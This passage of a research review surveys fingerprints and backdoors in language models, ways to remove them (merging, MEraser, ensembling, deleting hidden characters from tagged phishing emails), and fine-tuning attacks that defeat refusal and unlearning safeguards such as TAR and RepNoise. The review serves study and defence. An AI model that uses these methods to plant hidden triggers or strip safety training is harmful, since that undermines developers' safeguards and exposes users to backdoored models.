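*Instructional Fingerprinting* extended the method to text-generating models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each of its ten keys was a jumble of classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random tokens, and the model was trained to answer all of them with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The training set had 60 examples, including 50 ordinary instructions to keep the model working normally. Fingerprinting a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

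The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 73,000 instructions or conversations. How many fingerprints survived depended on how they had added them:

| Method | What the owner needs for the test | Fingerprints that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, key followed by the word "FINGERPRINT" | The model's answers | 32% to 44% in ten models, 78% in another |
| Full fine-tuning, key inside a dialogue | The model's answers | 100% in 11 of 12 tests, 75% in the other |
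| Training the embeddings and a private adapter | The suspect model's weights | 100% in all eleven models |

The 100% result for the adapter shows that the embeddings changed little, not that the suspect model still has the behaviour. To run the test, the owner takes only the embedding table from the suspect model and combines it with the adapter and the original layers. The test never uses the suspect model's other layers, which fine-tuning may have changed.

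The dialogue version did keep the behaviour. The researchers trained the model only on the response, not on the key's random text, which they think made the fingerprint harder to overwrite and damaged the model less. Fingerprints they added with LoRA were easier to erase, and the same was later true of the 15 backdoors in Llama.

Fine-tuning sometimes made the trigger less precise. One version of Llama 2 13B gave the secret response to 36% of prompts that resembled the keys. None of the models gave it to normal prompts, but someone who suspected a fingerprint could have found it without an exact key.

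### Thousands of fingerprints

Ten keys run out quickly if every test uses some up. The company that runs the suspect model sees the prompts, and other companies can block a key once it has been used as evidence, so in the worst case each key works only once. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to fit as many fingerprints as possible into one model in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*.

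Nasery and colleagues needed keys that a company couldn't easily filter. Using strings of random tokens does little damage to a model's abilities, but they are easy to spot. Ordinary sentences are harder to spot, but training a model to continue them with random words does more damage, because the model has to make a very unlikely word its top prediction. They therefore used ordinary sentences, written by a language model, with less surprising responses.

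Suppose a key ends with "For breakfast she drank", and the original model gives these probabilities for the next word:

| coffee | tea | water | juice | milk | cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The method sets aside the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, which here removes coffee, tea and water. It then picks the response at random from the next three. "Milk" is a sensible answer, but a model that always outputs its most likely word wouldn't normally output it. In the real fingerprints, the response had an average probability of 1.4%, which gives a −log p of about 4.3, compared with 13.8 for a one-in-a-million word, so training has much less to change. Nasery and colleagues limited the damage further by repeatedly pulling the weights back towards their original values and by mixing in text from the original model.

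The random choice also limits false matches. If the owner picks secretly from k candidates, an unrelated model can match with a probability of at most 1/k. For M fingerprints, the probability that at least m match by chance is then no more than

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

as long as m is greater than M/k. With k = 3, this gives:

| Fingerprints tested | Matches | Upper bound on the false-match probability |
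|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00014 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.0000007 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Under this guarantee, five matches out of ten are almost no evidence that a model is a copy, but 512 out of 1,024 leave no real doubt. A large set of fingerprints can therefore lose half its members and still identify a copy. The bound assumes the worst possible unrelated model, so the true risk of a false match is usually lower.

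Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B with little effect on its average score over six standard tests. They report that this is about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could add. They measured survival with up to 8,192 fingerprints, enough for about 80 tests of 100 keys each. Over 60% of those remained after two passes over Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. This was a mild test, because the learning rate was only 0.00001 and the fine-tuning wasn't meant to remove the fingerprints. It is unknown how many of the full 24,576 would survive.

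Having many fingerprints also helps an owner who licenses a model to several companies. If each copy has a different selection of fingerprints, the owner can tell which company broke the terms. Companies could get around this by comparing their copies' responses and hiding any that only some copies give. They would miss only the fingerprints that all their copies share.

Nasery and colleagues prove that enough fingerprints still let the owner identify at least one of the colluding companies. In the proof, each copy receives each fingerprint with probability 1/(2K), where K is the number of colluders. For 100 copies and a 1% risk of failure, the conditions in the proof require roughly these numbers:

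| Colluding companies | Fingerprints in total | Fingerprints in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,270 | 320 |
| 3 | 25,700 | 4,300 |
| 4 | 649,000 | 81,000 |

The demonstrated capacity of 24,576 fingerprints per model is enough for three colluders but not for four. Fewer fingerprints might be enough in practice, since the number in the proof is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest that would work. But the calculation assumes that no fingerprints have faded.

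### Fading, restoration and removal

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compared five watermarking schemes for image classifiers, including that of Adi and colleagues, and found that all of them weakened under ordinary fine-tuning. None was consistently the most durable. Watermarks usually lasted better when all the secret images had the same label, possibly because this takes up less of the network's capacity.

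More surprisingly, some of the faded marks came back when Ngo and colleagues retrained the classifiers on their original clean training data, which contained none of the secret images. In some cases, accuracy on the secret images returned to 100%. The researchers suggest that the original training had found weights that suited both the clean images and the mark. If fine-tuning hasn't moved the weights too far, retraining on the clean images pulls them back towards their earlier values and restores the mark. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed these marks without removing them. A malicious backdoor could return in the same way if someone retrained a repaired model on its original data.

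Restoration worked best when the secret images were unrelated to the classifier's task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It often failed when the secret images were ordinary training images with text on top, perhaps because both kinds of training kept changing the features these images shared with clean ones. After fine-tuning at higher learning rates, the recovered accuracy often swung between high and low values. The owner would also need permission to retrain the suspect model, either through a fine-tuning service or through a neutral third party.

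People who want to remove a mark can do much more than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) weakened marks without knowing what they looked like. They covered random parts of clean images with noise and trained classifiers to treat the covered and uncovered versions alike. With 20% of the original training data, this reduced the marks' success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. Accuracy fell by only 0.3% on handwritten digits and 1.7% on small photographs.

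Merging, which combines the weights of two models with a common ancestor, can remove a fingerprint from a language model with little compute. Suppose the fingerprint response originally scores 4 points below the model's top answer, and fingerprinting raises its score by 6, putting it 2 points ahead. Averaging the model's weights with those of an unmarked relative halves the weight change that fingerprinting made. If the score changes in proportion, the response gains only 3 points and stays 1 point behind, so the fingerprint disappears from the output. Merging may also shrink the owner's other improvements to the model, but many of them don't depend on one word scoring slightly higher than another.

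*KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging Llama 2 7B with a model specialised in mathematics quickly erased the fingerprints left by the full fine-tuning version of *Instructional Fingerprinting* and by Chain & Hash, a method that ties each response to a particular owner to prevent forged claims. *KinGuard* proposes teaching the model a body of private knowledge instead of separate pairs of keys and responses. The success rate of this fingerprint stayed near 100% with four merging methods and at every mixing ratio tested. It also did better than the alternatives after LoRA fine-tuning on three instruction sets.

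*ForgetMark* (2026) instead makes the model unlearn selected information and uses the resulting gaps as the fingerprint. In tests on Mistral 7B, this fingerprint resisted merging but faded as fine-tuning continued, because the model gradually returned to its original answers. So merging and fine-tuning have to be tested separately. The creators of each method also ran the comparisons with rival methods, and an independent comparison could come out differently.

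*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods now used to remove fingerprints deliberately. One of them, MEraser, first trains the model on mismatched prompts and answers to break the link between key and response, then repairs the model with clean data. Other attacks leave the weights unchanged. A company can run several models at once and keep only the words to which more than one model assigns a high probability. A response that only one model has learned then never reaches the user, however durable it is in that model's weights.

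### Tagging what a model writes

A fingerprint identifies a model to someone who can send it prompts, so it doesn't help the recipient of a suspicious email, who sees only the text. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes training open models to mark any phishing email they write, so that mail services can filter it out. The trigger is the request for such an email, and the tag can be an invisible character after "Dear" or "Subject". Unlike an ordinary text watermark, which marks everything a model writes, this tag is meant to appear only in harmful text.

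A simple text search can find the character. In one comparison, the search took less than a second, while having a language model classify the same emails took five to seven minutes. When the request contained the words "phishing email", the simplest version of *Paladin* tagged the resulting email almost every time.

But people can word a request for a phishing email differently, for example by asking for a message from a bank that gets the reader to click a link. With requests like these, the simplest version tagged between 0.4% and 14% of the emails. On Llama 3, a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers tagged 82% to 99%, but it also failed to treat more than 80% of ordinary emails as safe, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that it recognised phishing. On Qwen 2.5, the same version tagged only 35% to 43%.

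Pang and colleagues also tried tags that slightly change the model's choice of words. Changing an email's spacing can't remove these tags. But detecting them requires running the text through both the original and the tagged model and comparing the probabilities, which takes hundreds of times longer than a text search.

*Paladin* tests durability by fine-tuning the tagged models on 250 untagged phishing emails, using a small LoRA. Detection fell by more than 30% when the trigger was the explicit phrase and the tag was the invisible character, and changed little for the other combinations. The paper acknowledges that someone who knows about the tags can remove them by fine-tuning. For the invisible character, a program that deletes such characters from the finished email would be enough. The method therefore depends on users of the tagged models not knowing about it, which is hard to maintain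 for a method meant for widely used open models.

### Dead neurons as carriers

No published fingerprint for language models appears to use dead neurons, though their zero gradient makes them a natural choice. A ReLU neuron that fired only on a key would keep its weights during ordinary fine-tuning, so the fingerprint would be less likely to fade than a trained one. It would also have no effect on the model's answers to any text that didn't activate the neuron, whereas trained fingerprints can only limit the damage to the rest of the model.

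*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar published method, a watermark for image networks. It uses convolutional filters, which are small sets of weights that slide across an image. If the input to a filter is uniform, every weight in the filter gets the same gradient. A filter with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) might then become (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), where each weight has fallen by 0.1 and the differences between them are unchanged. Tang and colleagues store the watermark in patterns of these differences, which they describe as frequency components. They prove that the patterns stay exactly the same for uniform inputs and nearly the same for smooth ones.

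Real inputs are not uniform, so the protection is only approximate. The owner also has to see the suspect model's weights to read the mark. In principle, the owner could detect a dead-neuron fingerprint from the model's answers, but only if the key activates the neuron. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that someone who sets the weights can make a whole ReLU layer dead on every input. Such a layer could store a pattern of numbers to inspect later, but it couldn't respond to a key.

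Published work on deliberately silencing neurons mostly has other aims. That study's purpose was to attack privacy, and Li and colleagues wanted to damage the model. Nobody has tested whether a dead neuron would make a good tag, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- Most current language models use SiLU, which lets some gradient through, so the neuron's weights would slowly change.
- Anyone with the weights can prune neurons that are silent on ordinary text.
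- In models where dead neurons are rare, such as the SiLU models that Singh and Sajjad examined, one used as a tag would be easy to find.
- Changes in the layers below can stop the key from activating the neuron, even if its own weights are intact.

Merging would also weaken the tag, because averaging changes weights regardless of their gradients. The neuron in the earlier example has w = (1, 1), b = −3 and v = 2, and the input (2, 2) can stand for the key. If the corresponding neuron in an unmarked model has all its weights at zero, an equal merge gives w = (0.5, 0.5), b = −1.5 and v = 1. The output on the key falls from 2 to 0.5, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

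Keeping a neuron inactive on ordinary text also conflicts with making its key hard to filter. The neuron can most easily stay inactive if the key looks nothing like ordinary text, but companies can filter such keys. The natural sentences of Nasery and colleagues are harder to filter, but they share words and meanings with ordinary text, so a neuron that responded to one of them would be more likely to fire on other inputs. It would then receive gradients and lose its protection.

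A tag that is separate from everything else a model does is also easily lost when the model is distilled into a fresh one. Entangled watermarks instead make the network use similar features for the secret images and its normal task. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, image classifiers trained on the answers of a classifier with such a watermark still recognised 65% to 69% of three kinds of secret image. However, accuracy on the normal task was lower than with most other schemes.

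Dead neurons would protect a tag best against ordinary fine-tuning by someone who isn't trying to remove it. The dialogue version of *Instructional Fingerprinting* already protects against much of this fine-tuning, and it works on models without ReLU. A deliberate thief would probably find a tag in dead neurons easier to remove than a trained fingerprint that shares weights with useful abilities, which is hard to remove without damaging those abilities.

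### Objections to tagging

A fingerprint is a hidden behaviour, and users can't tell from the outside whether a model has only harmless ones. An owner can reduce this problem by announcing that the model contains fingerprints and publishing commitments to them. An auditor could later check that the committed responses were harmless. But the commitments don't cover behaviours the owner left out, so the user still has to trust the owner or search for backdoors. A user who removes unknown backdoors as a precaution may also erase the fingerprints, even if they aren't trying to hide where the model came from.

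The objection is stronger for *Paladin*, which marks what people write with the model and works only if they don't know about the marking. A mistaken tag could send someone's legitimate email to spam, and they might never find out why.

Someone who obtains a leaked key can block it or train the response away. They can also train an unrelated model to give the same response, so that the owner accuses the wrong company. Commitments prevent the imitator from claiming to be the owner, but they don't show whether a suspect model was copied or trained to imitate the fingerprint. The owner can settle this by testing the model with keys that have never leaked, since an imitator wouldn't know them.

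Having thousands of fingerprints helps only if losing some leaves the rest intact. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress similar ones, and Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints all consist of an ordinary sentence followed by a slightly unusual word. Training away a few hundred leaked fingerprints might therefore weaken thousands of secret ones. This is a guess from experiments with eight backdoors, but an owner could test it before release by unlearning some fingerprints and counting how many others survive.

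Research on durable tags can help attackers, because fingerprints and backdoors should both last through fine-tuning and leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. Attackers already have methods such as P-Trojan, and work on fingerprints has also produced removal methods that defenders can use. But a fingerprint has to survive attempts to remove it by people who suspect it is there, while many victims of a backdoor don't suspect anything, so a method good enough for fingerprints could be more than an attacker needs.

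Owners who find these risks too high can try to recognise a model without adding hidden behaviour to it, so there is no planted key to leak. Nasery and colleagues describe methods that learn to distinguish models by their normal answers, and others that compare internal representations when the weights are available.

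## How durable safeguards and unlearning are by comparison

Developers who release a model's weights train the model to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to forget dangerous knowledge. They want these safeguards to last, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. A safeguard's ability to survive such changes to the weights is called tamper resistance. Most safeguards fail quickly when someone trains against them, whereas some backdoors survive thousands of training steps.

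### What the person doing the training knows

Someone who wants to remove a safeguard knows what it blocks and can train directly on that behaviour, but they can't do the same for an unknown backdoor because they don't have the trigger.

The inner-product rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a model faced with a harmful request either refuses, with probability p, or complies. The safeguard's loss is −log p and the attacker's is −log(1 − p). Their gradients with respect to the score that decides between the two answers are −(1 − p) and p, so their product is

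−p(1 − p)

This is always negative, so every small step the attacker takes weakens the safeguard. If the updates applied directly to the score, with a learning rate of 1, four steps would lower the refusal rate from 95% to 44%. The attacker's gradient is p, so it is largest when the model is most likely to refuse. Clean training does not oppose a backdoor this directly.

A backdoor is also easy to suppress when the defender knows its trigger, as Bouger and colleagues' 20-step removals showed.

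This explanation is incomplete, because safeguards don't always fail quickly when someone trains the model on what they block, and they don't always survive training on unrelated data.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build lasting safeguards by simulating attacks during training. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its internal representations of dangerous text. It then repeats three steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

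1. Fine-tune the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving the model's other abilities.

If θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises

λ₁ × average tampering loss at attack(θ) + λ₂ × retain loss at θ

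Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights θ would affect the result of 64 training steps takes a lot of compute. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to θ.

The choice of tampering loss made a large difference. When the defence tried to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible worked better throughout the simulated attack.

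Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. The unprotected model scored 70.5%, and guessing would give 25%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most 500 steps long, models with four other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%, while the TAR model scored 35%. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

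The 35% average also hides some failures. Four of the 26 attacks brought the score back to 60% or more, and a real attacker needs only one that works.

### How much depends on the test

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier method that pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test always presented the examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

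The same happened with TAR. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score on the biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they had not been misreported. But a single failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because an attack with a 30% chance of working has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

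Changing the training software or the learning-rate schedule also changed the results. Qi and colleagues found that part of TAR's resistance came from instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, when very large gradients damaged the model. Attacks that avoided this instability were much more reliable, so TAR had made the knowledge harder to recover but had not removed it.

An early TAR model hadn't even lost access to the knowledge. It scored about 25% on the standard version of the test, but more than 45% when the questions were in a chat format and graders read its full answers. A later version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

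According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR team first claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the published version, the team claims resistance to hundreds. Qi and colleagues recommend such narrower claims and compare them to safe ratings such as TL-15, which means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Results from 2026

Broader tests reached similar conclusions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models, five of which had published defences. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model could reach a harmfulness score above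 0.74.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without a defence. But it reduced the model's accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

Some defences helped against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a tuned version of the Booster defence reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned Booster and TAR models all scored at least 0.82. Such a safeguard could still protect against accidents or careless users.

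Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2025 review that compares developers' claims with outside tests. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers could confirm resistance to several hundred at most.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on each of four models with an ordinary attack, fine-tuning on harmful examples, but ran it for an unusually long 3,375 steps. It repeated the attack at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on a similar scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

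Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences protect the model only near its released weights, or against a short simulated attack. Booster, for example, simulates a single harmful step. Continued training moves the model outside the range the defence covers. The developer can't counter this by also training for longer, because the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the released model.

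One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. VAA trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, with extra attention to the examples it handles worst. However, the protected Zephyr averaged 42.5% on four general tests before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the unprotected one. On another model protected by VAA, harmfulness rose but accuracy collapsed, which also leaves the attacker with little of use. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment is open to Qi and colleagues' criticism about random variation.

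### When harmless training removes a safeguard

In most of these attacks, the attacker trained the model on the behaviour that the safeguard was meant to block, which fits the explanation about what the attacker knows. But two safeguards also largely failed after training on data that contained none of the blocked material. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its score on the weapons-related questions after training on biology text that its developers had wanted it to remember.

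A likely reason is that the safeguard had suppressed the ability, in the sense used earlier for backdoors, without removing it. The ability would still have been in the weights, with only a small change keeping the model from using it, so almost any training that disturbed that change could restore the ability.

Safeguards also have to work on harmful requests that have much the same form as harmless ones, so the two probably produce similar activations in many layers. By the inner-product rule, training the model to comply with harmless requests will then affect harmful requests too. A backdoor can avoid this if its trigger produces unusual activations, as the long Shakespeare triggers of Cao and colleagues did. So a backdoor may outlast a safeguard partly because later training affects it less, regardless of what the trainer knows.

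### Keeping knowledge out of the model

The explanation also fails in the other direction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models long resisted attempts to restore this knowledge, even by people who knew exactly what was missing.

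O'Brien and colleagues' filter searched each document for terms from a blocklist. In one version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and put the harmless ones back. The stricter version used only the blocklist and removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and they found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

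They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't raise their scores on the dangerous subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material.

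An attacker can recover what a model has already learned by removing an ordinary safeguard, but has to teach a filtered model the subject. The 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the model's pretraining data, so it's not surprising that they couldn't fully make up for the missing documents.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They think getting good training data is a more serious obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and those cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

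The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage containing the answer. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When another team trained models on data without toxic text, the models were not consistently harder to make harmful, perhaps because rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on a few specialised documents.

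### Whether unlearning removes anything

It is hard to tell whether knowledge that a language model recovers after unlearning was ever removed, because the model might work out an answer from related facts. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided this problem by using small image classifiers. They made each classifier forget 500 training images and compared it with one trained from scratch without those images. The most informative images were unusual ones, such as odd pictures of aeroplanes, because a classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture.

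After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplane images was about 50%, roughly the same as for the classifier that had never seen them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained both kinds of classifier on only the remaining images. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at about 50% for the classifier that had never seen them, but rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearned ones. The remaining images can't have taught them the forgotten ones, so the information must have survived in the weights.

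The methods that best resisted this recovery had moved the weights furthest from their original values. A network with one weight shows why distance could matter. Suppose the loss on the remaining images is

(w² − 1)² / 4

which is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. The original network has w = 1, and it recognises a forgotten image only if w is above 0.9. If unlearning moves w to 0.6, the network no longer recognises the image. But two steps on the remaining images, with a learning rate of 0.5, take w to 0.79 and then 0.94, and the image returns. If unlearning had moved w to −0.6 instead, the same training would take it to −0.79 and −0.94. The network would do equally well on the remaining images and still not recognise the forgotten one.

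The loss in this example also has a peak at w = 0, between the two good values. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for such peaks by blending each classifier's weights with the original ones in different proportions. They found one between the original classifier and the one trained from scratch, but not between the original and the unlearned classifiers that recovered most easily. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to recovery better than peaks did. A method designed to create a peak resisted recovery less well than methods that only pushed the weights further away.

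The new methods built on this idea, including one that adds random noise to every weight and then retrains, were much more resistant than the older ones. The link with distance is therefore more than a coincidence, but distance can't be enough by itself, because changing only weights that the forgotten images don't depend on would increase it without removing anything. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

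Retraining on new images of the same kind led to weaker recovery than retraining on the original training images. This matches Ngo and colleagues' finding that some watermarks returned when they retrained a classifier on its original clean data.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned a skill doesn't remove the skill either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost indistinguishable on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and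 copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a method of removal. They first suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model learns what the suppressed model does but not what is hidden in its weights. Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly damages the old weights:

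damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Here α, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 whose noise value is 0.5 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the suppressed one until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the abilities worth keeping, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A higher α makes the suppressed ability harder to relearn but increases the compute needed for the repair. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a similar process that repeatedly blends the weights with random ones.

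At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from small models made to forget Korean or arithmetic. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of weapons-related knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5%, and some other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they gave the model too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining did.

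UNDO could also weaken a backdoor in a dead neuron, although nobody has tested this. With α = 0.6 and no noise, UNDO would change the earlier example neuron from w = (1, 1), b = −3 and v = 2 to w = (0.4, 0.4), b = −1.2 and v = 0.8. Its output on the trigger (2, 2) would fall from 2 to 0.32. The neuron would still be dead on the clean input (0.5, 1), so repair training on that input couldn't restore its weights.

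### Survival compared

The table gives the best results for each kind of change, and most examples of each did worse. The figures don't give an exact ranking of the rows, because the experiments measured different things and the effect of a training step depends on the learning rate and batch size. Where the behaviour was still intact when a test ended, the figure is only a minimum.

| Change to the model | Who controls later training | What that person knows | Longest survival measured |
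|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | A later user or a defender | At most, that there may be a backdoor | Supervised, preference and reinforcement training, with a final trigger rate of 92.7% when each prompt had 32 tries |
| Fingerprint | Whoever copied the model | At most, that there may be a fingerprint | Fine-tuning on up to 73,000 examples, with every key still working in 11 of 12 tests |
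| Refusal safeguard | Anyone with the weights | Which requests the model refuses | 3,375 steps for VAA on Zephyr in the tests of Zloczower and colleagues, with a large loss of ability |
| Filtered pretraining data | Anyone with the weights | Which subject is missing | 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens in the tests of O'Brien and colleagues |
| Unlearning reinforced with TAR | Anyone with the weights | Which subject the model unlearned | Many 500-step attacks in the tests of Tamirisa and colleagues, but not the best runs of Qi and colleagues |
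| Unlearning followed by distillation | Anyone with the weights | Which ability the model unlearned | 500 steps in the small models of Lee and colleagues, with relearning about as slow as in a model that never had the ability |
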